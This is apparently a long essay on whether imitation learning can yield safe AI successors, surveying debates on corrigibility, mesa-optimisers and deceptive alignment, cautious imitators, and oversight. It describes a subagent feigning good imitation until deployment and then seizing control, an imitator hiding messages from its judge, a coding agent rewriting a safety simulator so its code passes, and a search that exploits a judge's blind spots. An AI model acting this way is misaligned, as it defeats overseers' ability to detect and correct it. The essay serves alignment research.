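Cohen did not see why good prediction wouldn't be enough. He argued that an imitator approximating the best possible prediction of the human will learn to do whatever the human does that it can learn. Too little data or a poor approximation could cause the block-stacking failure, but he saw that as a fault in the particular system. He took the complaint that people really want the robot to get the task done as a wish for safe general AI. He thought anyone who could show that a more capable option than imitation is safe should use it.

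His reply is strongest when the imitator can nearly match the person. A clumsy arm could prevent that, but so could a network that is too small, too few examples, or training that settles on a poor solution. Christiano later explained that he had mostly been thinking of systems that imitate an amplified human, and a system that copies a person working with many assistants will eventually meet work it cannot match. A collapsed pile of blocks does no damage, but errors in copying a researcher could. If the researcher usually finds the fault in a design but occasionally misses it, an imitator that cannot find faults can still perfectly copy the misses.

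### Making the task easier to copy

Christiano also suggested working around the problem by having the human change how they do the task so that the machine can follow. The procedure involves a human called Hugh, an AI called Arthur that is learning the task, and an AI called Eva that judges. The task might be to write an explanatory document of a certain quality, and it doesn't need a formal definition of success.

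1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at both results and guesses which came from whom.
3. Hugh must always succeed. Within that limit, he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
4. Training rewards Arthur only for making its work look like Hugh's. Nothing tells Arthur what the task is.
5. They repeat this until Eva cannot tell the two apart, or until Hugh or Arthur can make no further progress.

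Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure. Since Hugh always succeeds, Eva can identify Arthur whenever it fails, so Arthur can fool Eva only by succeeding. In the blocks example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds, and Arthur would then have a success it could copy.

The procedure can get stuck. Eva may find a rule that divides all the ways of doing the task into two groups, where Arthur can't use any method in one group and Hugh can't use any in the other. Christiano says that the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do a task if Eva can't learn such a rule. The intersection may be able to do much less than either can alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can cross a room, but their intersection cannot move at all. The intersection also can't do any task that either of them can't do. Reaching Arthur's full abilities would also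 require bootstrapping, and Christiano was unsure how often that would work.

Much therefore depends on whether Hugh can see what Eva is looking for. Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the AI cannot learn to do so. Eva learns that whoever collects stars is human, and an AI trained to satisfy this rule may try to collect stars and score very few points, although it could have matched the human's score by other means. If Hugh knows the rule, he can stop collecting stars, and Eva then has to find another difference. If Eva is a simple model, Hugh can read the rule directly. If Eva is a large neural network, he might need a good deal of help, possibly from other AI assistants.

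After training, Arthur would usually act alone. Sometimes, either at random or because another system suspects a mistake, everything pauses before Arthur's chosen action takes effect. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's choice, then produces an action that he approves of and that Eva might mistake for Arthur's. Eva guesses which action is whose, and Arthur gains a point if the guess is wrong and loses one if it is right. Christiano argues that this is safe because only Hugh aims at any result in the outside world. Hugh is very unlikely to choose a catastrophic action, so if Eva can recognise one, it will attribute it to Arthur.

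Cohen thought the scheme might combine the worst of both approaches, or at least do no better than plain imitation. He also worried at first that Arthur would have a reason to disable Eva, but then noted that in the adversarial networks of the time, the learner only received corrections from the judge and did not model the judge as something in the world. Yudkowsky argued that such a judge must be at least as clever as the system it judges and that people must be able to trust it, which leaves open how to get one.

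### Relying on correction instead of exactness

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that a group of well-meaning parts can add up to something harmful, but Christiano replied that the harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. The imitations would "mess up all over the place", but he aimed to ensure that being much duller than the people they imitated did not make them dangerous. The approach also requires that a more capable overseer can see when an agent has chosen an action for its bad side effects, and that people can find the rare situations in which an agent would behave terribly. Christiano said he would largely give up hope for the approach if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

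Christiano wanted these imperfect agents to be corrigible. *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct it, stay informed and keep control. He argues that this disposition tolerates error. An AI that simply pursues a slightly wrong version of someone's preferences will build successors with the same mistake or a worse one. A corrigible AI with the same mistake still acts on the person's wish to have it corrected, so it builds successors that are closer to what the person wants. Small errors therefore need not be fatal, because they are corrected as AI systems design their successors. Christiano describes this as a broad basin of attraction.

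The argument depends on why the AI accepts correction. If it does so only because it shares a person's long-term goals and correction happens to serve them, a slight difference in goals makes the AI and the person adversaries. Christiano has in mind an AI that acts on the person's short-term preferences, including that it switch off when asked. He thinks an AI needs only a rough model of people to predict that they don't want it to deceive them. He argues that judging whether a plan misleads someone is much easier than inventing a clever deception.

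If Christiano is right, a limited imitator only needs to reliably understand a few things that nearly everyone wants from an assistant. He tested the idea on a critic by asking whether humans could serve as safe assistants to aliens. The critic doubted it at first, because avoiding disaster might require knowing endless details about the aliens. The critic later found it more plausible, reasoning that there are few ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are easy to recognise.

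Christiano cautioned that some seemingly small changes would still make an agent lose its corrigibility, so designers would have to ensure that the likely errors are ones it can recover from. He added that a model that has learned to be corrigible may fail to be so in unfamiliar conditions, and that its corrigibility cannot protect against this failure. Yudkowsky was less willing to rely on learned corrigibility. He feared that a system might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it reconsidered the same principle with greater intelligence. He wanted a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano put the chance that a clean and useful concept of that kind exists at about 50%.

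Other critics have questioned whether such a basin is likely to exist. A point is at the bottom of a basin only if the ground rises in every direction, and a large AI system can change in millions of directions. If each of a million directions had an independent 99.999% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be about 0.005%. Defenders answer that the directions are not independent and that training and redesign explore only a few of them. Max Harms, who has also argued for a basin around corrigibility, thinks that large deliberate redesigns have a good chance of moving a system out of it. Designing a successor often involves a redesign that large.

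Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that the ravine image hides the real difficulty. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake, but whose ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks, but to prepare for the storm the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Similarly, no early test reproduces the conditions of an AI that has run ten large research projects, redesigned itself and thought hard about its own motives. For example, the AI might have behaved well by imagining what an overseer would approve of, which stops working once it knows the overseer's blind spots. Gillen considers the iterative path almost certain to fail, though he grants that a search for possible flaws can turn up many far-fetched ones.

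A commenter asked why a corrigible AI could not raise the alarm as it entered new conditions, before the emerging problems took over. Gillen accepted that this could happen, for example if the AI's view of how much its overseer knows changed gradually. But he thought most of the cases he had in mind would be more sudden, because a mind that notices it does not endorse a habit tends to notice all at once. Another reader pointed out that people who leave a religion often do so in stages, with doubts that others can see, and Gillen agreed that the comparison was fair. How developers respond to a warning matters a great deal, because the easiest response, training the model on examples until the worrying behaviour stops, can remove the evidence while leaving its cause in place.

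## Whether a trained imitator could have aims of its own

Training scores an imitator on its behaviour, so a system can get a perfect score for the wrong reasons. Even if the behaviour it copies is safe, the trained system may not be. Suppose one neural network works out what a researcher would write next and writes it. A second network has a goal unrelated to research and writes the same words because matching the researcher serves that goal for now. Behaviour cloning scores the networks only on the probabilities they give to the researcher's words, so the two score equally well. More examples of the same kind will not separate them, because their behaviour differs only when imitation stops serving the second network's goal.

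A mesa-optimiser is a goal-directed process that arises inside a trained system. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training on human behaviour would produce one with harmful goals, and about how capable the imitator would be by the time one appeared.

### A safe target and the arguments against it

Cohen and Hutter, whose paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, think a trained imitator probably would not have aims of its own. They observe that no human has ever taken over the world, which shows that human behaviour is safe to copy. To extend this to the trained system, they add that training is an intensive search for something indistinguishable from a human, so anyone who expects the search to end in a takeover should explain carefully how. They restate six such explanations in their own words and reject them all. Two of the six had only cautious support from their proposers.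 Christiano thinks his is possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build, and the writer Gwern Branwen considered his plausible enough to discuss.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that predicting a person well sometimes requires deciding what to think about. A good predictor may therefore contain a part that chooses what to think about in order to predict accurately. Control over humanity would help with most goals, so this part would seek it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part's choices have only ever affected the computation leading to the next prediction. A model in which they affect nothing else fits all the part's experience, and is simpler than one in which they also affect the outside world. To compare its options, the part would need to know what would follow from choices it does not make. The predictor does have to understand the Earth, which includes the computer it runs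 on, but an accurate description of the Earth does not contain that information.

The AI researcher David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a human would". An imitator might learn the simpler rule, and following it could involve seizing every available resource. Cohen and Hutter answer that no person in the training examples has taken over the world to be sure of finishing a task, so the examples don't fit the simpler rule. A rule that applied human standards in most situations and perfect optimisation in a few would be more complicated than one that applied human standards throughout.

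In Branwen's 2022 version, a text imitator comes to believe it is writing the story of a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human novelist doesn't know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of the novelist would not produce a plan that works. This reply assumes that the system is predicting what a human author would write. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and several colleagues warn that a predictor might instead predict the output of a malign AI, and suggest choosing the predictor's input carefully so that it predicts people.

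### The Cartesian demon

Christiano's argument dates from 2016. Cohen and Hutter named it after Descartes' worry that a demon might be feeding him all his experiences. In their restatement, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Imitating people means predicting them, and predicting a complicated world well means taking many complicated explanations of the data seriously.
2. A good predictor favours explanations that match the data so far.
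3. In some of these explanations, intelligent beings broadcast the data on purpose, in case a predictor is simulating them.
4. Broadcasting could be cheap, and beings who choose at random what to broadcast could happen to match the data exactly.
5. Once the predictor relies on them, they can insert well-timed mistakes that lead people to build an AI serving the beings' interests.
6. "Intelligent beings promote their interests" is a simple idea, so a predictor that prefers simple explanations should take this one seriously.

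Cohen and Hutter mainly dispute how simple the explanation is. Christiano supposes that the beings choose among worlds that are important and open to manipulation, and that ours is one. But an explanation could leave out the beings and have the data come directly from such a world. Either explanation must specify which world it is and where in that world someone recorded the data, so including the beings doesn't shorten that part of the description. If the predictor halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit in its description, and the beings add 40 bits, the explanation with them gets about a trillionth of the weight of the one without them.

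Christiano's argument therefore works only if a few simple laws that give rise to such beings can specify the important and exploitable worlds in fewer bits than a direct description. Cohen and Hutter doubt this because the beings must be not only intelligent but also willing to spend resources on a scheme that will probably fail and whose success they can't verify. If such a scheme were nevertheless the simplest explanation of a stream of data, people would have the same reason to believe it about their own lives.

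### The rational subroutine

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that an imitator that can simulate a person working out how to achieve something must itself be able to work out how to achieve things. He concluded that the imitator will probably discover that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its ends, and will therefore do so.

Cohen and Hutter object that this confuses two kinds of planning. People plan competently but a little lazily, and an imitator needs to reproduce only that. Their more basic objection is that a planning routine just takes in a goal, a list of available actions and an account of their effects, and returns a plan. If the person is arranging to have computers manufactured, the routine might return a series of emails to send and payments to make. This plan has no effect until something carries it out, and the imitator ran the routine only to predict the person's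 next keystrokes. The routine would be dangerous if its available actions were writing values into the memory of the computer running it, because returning the plan would then carry it out. Imitating a human planner gives the imitator no reason to run the routine with those actions.

The objection is convincing for a system that only makes predictions. But people who use an imitator to design a successor will carry out its plans, so they are no longer protected by its output going unused. They must instead rely on the imitator producing plans that a person would have made.

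### Deceptive alignment

The argument from Hubinger and his co-authors, published in 2019, applies most directly to neural networks. Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitation:

1. Training could produce a network that simulates what a person would do and outputs the result.
2. It could instead produce a network in which a goal-directed part, the subagent, controls the output.
3. The subagent correctly believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how training changes it, and that its outputs in later use will affect the world.
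4. During training, it therefore makes sure that the network imitates well, so that training leaves it unchanged.
5. Once people put the network to use, it acts to gain control and pursue its goal.

Hubinger's paper claimed only that deception of this kind could happen, and its examples came from reinforcement learning. Hubinger maintains that the reasoning applies to any training method. Cohen and Hutter reply that showing how one algorithm might fail is not evidence about another.

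Cohen and Hutter also reject the beliefs in the third step. Training favours a subagent only if it helps the network predict people, and the subagent can do that while treating the world as ending when the current prediction is finished. It doesn't need to believe that "it" will still exist after the next update. This is less reassuring for an imitator of AI researchers than for one of, say, chess players, because AI researchers write constantly about training, updates and deployment, and a network that predicts them well must represent all of these. Cohen and Hutter would answer that knowing how networks are trained is different from treating one of those networks as oneself, and that a planner can work well without any view about what it is.

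Their other objection is that the subagent could not protect itself. During training, its only useful job is to approve the simulated person's answer every time, and "a rock could do that". Training should therefore replace it with something simpler, or put that part of the network to better use. Even if the same parameters implement both the simulated person and the subagent, continued training would favour the simulation. They compare this to a network that learns to name the subjects of pictures and the artists of audio recordings. If training continues with pictures alone, its ability to name the artists fades.

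Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built. They also don't measure how quickly training would gradually remove a subagent. A developer can rely on the argument less if they stop training early or if their model keeps the subagent for an unforeseen reason.

Hubinger is much less willing to rely on training alone. If developers know only that a model behaves like Bob, a trusted person, he considers it clearly unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train, because its real goal may happen to produce behaviour like Bob's. He suggests aiming for an imitator whose objective concerns its own outputs and not the state of the world. Such a system would have no reason to seize more computers to imitate Bob better. He thinks fairly simple systems of this kind exist, but that ensuring training produces one would take a lot more work.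 Even so, he and his colleagues believe predictive models present the easiest version of this problem that they know of.

### The alien actress

Yudkowsky thinks an exact imitator must be smarter than the person it imitates, and he compares it to an alien actress who has to predict what a person will do. If he is right, training might produce an intelligence that studies the person from outside rather than simulating the person, as its designers had hoped. Wyeth explains the difference in ability by comparing sampling with prediction.

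Suppose a program simulates a woman typing. Each run produces one sample of what she might write. Training an imitator usually requires the probability of the word she did write, given everything before it. A single sample is little help, because it will almost never match her text. One could run the simulation many times, keep only the runs that reproduce her text so far, and count which words come next. But if she has written six words, each with a probability of one in ten, only about one run in a million will match. More sophisticated methods exist, but they also tend to work less well as the number of possible texts grows. An imitator that gives good probabilities is therefore doing something harder than simulating her, and Wyeth accepts that a mesa-optimiser might arise to do it. He is unsure whether it would have long-term goals beyond prediction.

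Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes how this affects the choice of training method. Developers can reward an imitator for fooling a judge, which requires only samples and lets the imitator score well if there is an efficient way to imitate the person. But an imitator that produces pictures could hide messages in them that the judge can't detect. Scoring the imitator on the probabilities it assigns to the person's behaviour removes the hidden messages, but there is no guarantee that behaviour that can be imitated efficiently can also be assigned probabilities efficiently. This scoring also makes absolute failure harder to notice. A judge who knows that people always solve their Sudoku puzzles can see that an imitator has failed to solve one, whereas a poor probability score might only mean that the person is unpredictable.

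If a person's behaviour is fully determined, sampling it and predicting it are equally hard, since one run of the simulation gives the answer. Wyeth's remedy is therefore to give the imitator recordings of the person's brain activity and other bodily measurements, which make her next action much easier to predict. Very recent recordings would let the network read off a decision she had already made, so he would supply older and older ones as training went on. He would also train the network from scratch, because a large existing model might already be much smarter than the person and a new one probably would not be.

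Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is making sure the network has to predict only the person and not the world around her, which would require a very carefully constructed environment. Wei Dai was sceptical because machine learning has long struggled with situations unlike the training data, and he had not heard of much progress. Wyeth agreed that the problem is hard but thought that both practice and theory were improving. His plan is a sketch of how to learn an emulation, and it offers little to someone whose imitator has only a researcher's papers and code to learn from.

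### Whether imitation or optimisation comes first

Christiano accepts that imitation could eventually produce a system of the kind Yudkowsky describes, but he asks whether this happens before or after imitators become more capable than people. He distinguishes two ways imitation and optimisation might be connected. A model might plan because it is copying people who plan, as when it continues a transcript of someone solving a problem. A faithful copy of this kind would tend to plan for human aims. Or a model might imitate people by using an internal planner, which works out what they would do because predicting them is its task. This planner could have any aim that predicting well helps it achieve.

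The language models of the time seemed to Christiano to be strongly of the first kind. It was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by making the solution necessary for predicting someone. He took each stronger model with this property as weak evidence that any change would come later than Yudkowsky expected. He did not claim to know when, and said that even odds seemed a more reasonable starting point. He also pointed out that imitators can outperform people without being optimisers of the dangerous kind, because a fast imitation of an ordinary person, or an imitation of a person with powerful tools, already does.

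Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued that the change should come as models grow. A neural network large enough to contain a model of a brain could in principle represent an honest imitation. But a brain takes a very long description, so a learner that gives shorter descriptions more weight gives the honest imitation little weight at the start. Because human brains are not random, a reasoner who understood evolution and the rest of the world could infer many of their features. A description of that reasoner might be much shorter than a description of the brain. If it were 1,000 bits shorter, it would start with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight, and examples that both explain equally well would not change that ratio.

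Kosoy expects the reasoner to be an agent with goals because, in her theory, reasoning this good cannot be fully separated from choosing actions. She therefore expects the change to come before AI succeeds at any task that needs the same kind of reasoning, such as inferring facts about human brains from the wider world. She could not name a concrete milestone, but thought it plausible that the language models of the time had not reached that point.

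Another participant objected that description length may be the wrong measure, because many simple procedures are too slow to run inside a neural network. The network's limited computing time might therefore exclude the reasoner. Kosoy was not optimistic that it would, because the reasoner would probably add little to the large amount of computation already needed to emulate a brain. Her argument becomes stronger as the imitator improves. A rough imitator that copies researchers' habits has little need for a hidden reasoner, but one accurate enough to be trusted with a new design problem may need it much more.

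### Comparing many predictors

If nobody can tell an honest predictor from a treacherous one by looking inside, people could train many predictors and compare them. Testing each predictor against human behaviour takes many samples, around seven million by Yudkowsky's estimate, and it fails if a predictor behaves perfectly until it chooses to do harm.

*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers the possibility that one of the predictors is "actually evil". Questions arrive one at a time. If the predictors with good records roughly agree on the answer, the system gives that answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the human, gives the human's answer, and scores every predictor against it. A treacherous predictor can't do harm alone, because the first time it departs from the others, the question goes to a person. The scheme needs at least one good predictor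 to remain trusted, and it is practical only if the system rarely has to ask the human.

The 2022 proof by Cohen and colleagues makes an idea of this kind precise. Their imitator starts with a list of models of the human and a weight for each, and updates the weights whenever it sees the human act. At each step it takes the models seriously whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models ranked at or above them. The probability that it takes action a by itself is the lowest that any of these models gives:

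imitator(a) = min over the trusted models of model(a)

When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the human to act.

In one example of the method, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For one type of restaurant, the trusted models gave probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The correct value was 0.22, and the imitator used the lowest of these, 0.11. Over 20 runs of about 12,000 recommendations each, the imitator asked the agent for help an average of 487 times per run, or about 4% of the time, and no client quit.

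The proof gives strong protection against acts that the human would never take. If the true model of the human is among the trusted ones, the lowest probability that any trusted model assigns to such an act is zero, so the imitator never takes it, however many treacherous models are trusted too. In the restaurant example, where all 531,441 models start with equal weight, the chance that the true model ever drops out of the trusted set is at most about five in a billion.

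Other parts of the guarantee are much weaker in practice. The proof bounds the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking for help. In the restaurant example this bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, far too large to explain why the imitator asked so rarely. The guarantee for acts that the human might take only very rarely is also loose. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a summary of the result, states it as a limit over a series of increasingly unlikely events, not over time. The imitator's risk approaches zero as the human's does, but the human's risk may have to be extremely small before the bound is useful.

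The method needs a true model of the human on its list. It also needs someone to choose α well without knowing that model's starting weight, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general guidance on how to do so. The results that compare whole courses of events also assume that the world responds to an action the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it. That assumption would fail if someone tried to manipulate the imitator because it is an AI.

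### Aims that come from further training

The imitator in this proof is deliberately cautious. An ordinary Bayesian imitator instead averages over all its models according to their weights. In their later work on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues show that this average can include models that would later stop imitating the human. Any model of the human can be changed so that it behaves identically until some event happens, such as an email to the White House, and then pursues a goal as effectively as possible. If the event has never happened, the two models have made the same predictions, so the data cannot distinguish them. The changed model has less weight only because its description is longer. If describing the event, the goal and the switch takes 50 extra bits, the changed model has about 10⁻¹⁵ of the original's weight.

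Someone who only samples from the imitator will almost never see that behaviour. A reward-seeking system trained to stay close to the imitator can switch to it deliberately, and incurs a penalty of only about 35 nats, once, however long it runs. More data on the human barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. This result is consistent with Cohen's optimism about imitation, since the goal comes from the reward and the imitator only fails to rule out the behaviour that serves it.

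The experiment that accompanies the proof used an agent built on a language model called Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student, whom Mixtral also played, replied in a positive tone. In each conversation, the agent could depart from Mixtral's predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agent learned to say nothing, and the student often said nothing in return. The agent used most of its permitted departure to start this pattern. After that, silence was the likely continuation, so maintaining it required almost no further departure. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

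Ten nats is enough for the agent to always behave in a way that has a probability of one in 22,000 conversations under Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student's remarks with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. The experiment did not test another step in their argument, that the best way to earn reward is generally simple. They concede that current systems are too weak to show the full failure their theory predicts.

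They propose measuring the penalty against the cautious imitator, which gives each act the lowest probability that any of its trusted models gives it. If the true model stays among them, any system within a given distance of this imitator is within the same distance of the human. This restores the infinite penalty for acts the human would never take. The system must sometimes stop and ask for help, and staying close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people.

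Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator. An obvious substitute is to train several networks and take the lowest probability among them. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks that learn from the same data in the same way could easily share a mistake, and their agreement would then stop the system from asking for help when it most needs to.

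## Whether a narrow imitator can judge the design of a successor

Even an imitator with no aims of its own can approve a dangerous design by mistake. In Chantiel's minimal case, an AI improves an algorithm while knowing little about people except that it should not take over the world. The case depends on four claims, though Chantiel never listed them:

1. Improving an AI requires only a few human judgements.
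2. A system can learn those judgements reliably.
3. They stay reliable on the designs that the system will actually consider.
4. "Does not take over the world" is one of them.

### How narrow the judgement is

Chantiel later gave examples that count against the minimal case. Replying to the idea that iterated amplification helps people who have only narrow models of human behaviour, Chantiel argued that such models are rarely enough. An AI that makes films has to know what people consider a happy ending, what they can follow, and when a little confusion adds mystery. An AI that writes learning materials or the news covers so many subjects that it needs a general understanding of what confuses people. An AI that plans people's work has to consider that they like novelty and autonomy and dislike embarrassment, boredom and pressure. If it creates a new industry, it has to consider these preferences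 for jobs that nobody has held before.

Judging a general-purpose successor draws on the same broad knowledge, because the successor will itself write explanations and plan people's work. This is less obvious for an algorithm than for something people have to enjoy, since a program can measure whether a network runs faster or predicts text more accurately. Chantiel could reply that the successor can learn about people itself, and that its designer only has to rule out disaster.

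That is a lower standard, and Christiano has tried to make it precise. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses his notion of acceptable behaviour, under which people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. A dull film is acceptable in this sense. The argument for corrigibility also supports Chantiel here, since even a rough model of people is enough to predict that they do not want to be deceived.

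However, a design is harder to judge than an action. Most people would recognise a takeover if someone described one, but a design consists of code, data and training settings. The judge has to predict what the trained system will do in situations that nobody has seen, which takes knowledge of machine learning, computer security and the ways people misuse tools. Although the verdict is just "safe" or "unsafe", reaching it takes expertise, just as it takes an engineer to judge whether a bridge is safe. An imitator of everything alignment researchers do might have broad enough knowledge, but it would no longer be narrow.

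An AI could also cause a disaster without trying to control anyone. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. The code would then fail the safety tests, so the agent changes the simulator. The result could be a catastrophic blackout. People can forbid any particular failure once they have thought of it, but there are too many to list in advance.

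Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a designer must convey about what people value before a highly capable agent can safely pursue outcomes on their behalf:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(v || u)

Here v is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and u is roughly the value that results when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal. KL is the divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities v and u. The remaining term, p, is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If v is 0.5, u is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the divergence is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

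Half a megabyte is a small amount of information, so the bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer than that figure assumes. Marklund and colleagues think they are. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. They relax this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the information required would still be very large. Chantiel's case depends on the original assumption being badly wrong, because a short rule such as "don't take over the world" excludes an enormous number of outcomes at once. The energy grid example suggests that this rule leaves many other outcomes to deal with.

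### Doing the job and nothing else

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test the program by running it on thousands of scrambled cubes and counting the moves. If the program also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile phone signals, it still solves the cube just as well and gets the same score. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. People can check that the program does X, but they want it to do X and nothing else, and they can't write a simple score for the absence of every possible side effect. A test for phone signals would rule out only one of them.

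A careless developer can train on the score for X straight away, while a careful one has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thinks it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a project. In Christiano's slightly different account of the cause, training selects the system only for X but may produce one that pursues Y, and its actions then serve both X and Y.

An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer avoids the problem because the programmer would not have added the phone signals. A narrow imitator of the programmer's judgement does not avoid it, because it learns from designs that people accepted or rejected, and if none of those designs hid anything, its training would not teach it to look for hidden functions. If one design in a million had a hidden function, a judge that never looked for one would still be right 99.9999% of the time about whether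 a design had one. DeepMind (2019) pointed out that testing a system on data separate from its training data reveals its average performance, not its worst-case performance. So a system may well learn to judge reliably whether a design works, and people can confirm that it has, but the same tests give them very little evidence that it can judge whether the design also does something else.

### Informed oversight and worst-case training

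Christiano's answer to this problem has two parts: giving a system a good training signal and preventing rare catastrophes. Ziegler, an AI safety researcher, credits him with this general division of the problem in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022).

The training signal requires what Christiano calls informed oversight. Suppose an overseer wants original art and the AI copies an obscure painting. The overseer sees good work, and only the AI has the information that would reveal the copying. Christiano therefore wants the overseer to be more intelligent than the AI and to have some access to its thinking. For example, a second system that writes explanations could share the AI's internal parameters, giving it access to whatever the AI uses to produce a picture.

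The overseer could more simply ask, "Would I approve of this if I had thought of it myself?" But people generally understand why their own plans work, and they may not know why a plan found by another system succeeds. A critic replied that every action has countless consequences that nobody understands, so an overseer who rejected everything they didn't fully understand would reject every action. One possible solution is for the overseer to understand just enough to be sure that the AI is not using its intelligence for something harmful. That may be much easier than understanding everything the AI does, but nobody has stated precisely how much understanding is enough.

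To prevent rare catastrophes, Christiano considers three techniques:

- In adversarial training, people or another AI search for inputs that make the system fail, and the system then trains on them.
- In verification, someone proves that no input leads to a failure.
- Transparency means examining the system's internal workings to see what might make it misbehave.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried adversarial training on a narrow learned judge, a classifier meant to block any story continuation in which someone gets hurt. They built a tool to help people find continuations that the classifier wrongly let through. Training the classifier took this deliberate search for mistakes even though "someone gets hurt" is a far simpler idea than "this successor is unsafe".

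Christiano illustrates the limit of searching for failures by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A day's search then reaches the 16th failure, a year's search the 24th and a thousand years' search the 34th. New situations will keep arising long after the search stops. Verification has no such limit, but it needs a formal definition of failure, which one commenter considered a deal-breaker unless people combine verification with other methods.

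Christiano argues for transparency on the grounds that a harmful plan takes intelligence. Training makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training, so a part that could carry out a clever betrayal must already be active on the training examples, where people can look for it. He compares this to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens tested only behaviour, they might conclude that humans always solve problems faithfully, but looking inside the humans' heads could reveal that they do so only because they fear death. He warns that repeatedly training away the faults found by inspection may leave only those that people can't understand.

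Christiano thinks all of these techniques are much more likely to work if the overseer is significantly more intelligent than the system it examines. A narrow imitator judging a more capable successor is in the opposite position. Christiano looks to amplification to keep the overseer more intelligent than the system, but Chantiel's minimal case has no equivalent.

### How search finds the judge's mistakes

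A judge that is almost always right can still pass more bad designs than good ones. Suppose only one of 100,000 candidate designs is good, and the judge passes every good design and one in 10,000 bad ones. About ten bad designs will pass along with the good one, so a design that passes has about a one in eleven chance of being good.

| Good designs among 100,000 | Bad designs the judge passes | Bad designs that get through, on average | Chance that a passed design is good |
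|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 | 99% |

Making a judge pass a thousand times fewer bad designs improves the odds that an accepted design is good as much as making good designs a thousand times more common, but the judge's strictness is harder to confirm. To be 95% confident that a judge passes fewer than one bad design in 10,000, people would have to show it about 30,000 bad designs and see it reject every one. For one in ten million, they would need about 30 million. Having an imitator of competent researchers propose the designs may be more practical, since many of its proposals should be sound. This advantage shrinks as the search moves beyond what researchers would have proposed, which is where people hope to find a much more capable successor.

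The table also assumes that the designs were not made with the judge in mind, which is no longer true when a search uses the judge's scores to improve them. Each time the judge rejects a design, the search revises it and keeps whatever raises the score. If the judge recognises hidden functions because they make a program unusually long, the search will arrive at shorter hidden functions. The judge's error rate on designs from this search could be close to 100%, even if it is still one in 10,000 on ordinary designs. And if it takes an hour to find a design that fools the judge and a month to find a good one, the search will stop at the design that fools the judge.

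How people use the judge therefore matters. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a system is more likely to exploit a helper, such as a judge, when the helper directly provides its training signal, and less likely to when the system's goal has little to do with the helper's output. Developers could train against one judge and keep another for a final check. But if they keep making new designs until one passes, they can end up selecting a bad design that fools the final check too. Even if nobody learns anything from the rejections, when 10,000 bad designs each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes.

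Christiano thinks that searching, or trying many actions and choosing the one with the best score, is too useful to give up if a safe AI is to compete with other AI systems, so people have to fix the weaknesses in the judge anyway. A critic agreed that the search will happen but argued that it matters who runs it. An overseer can decide in each case how many candidates to try and which kinds to avoid, whereas a training process searches blindly, with whatever precautions its designers chose beforehand.

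### Learned judges in experiments

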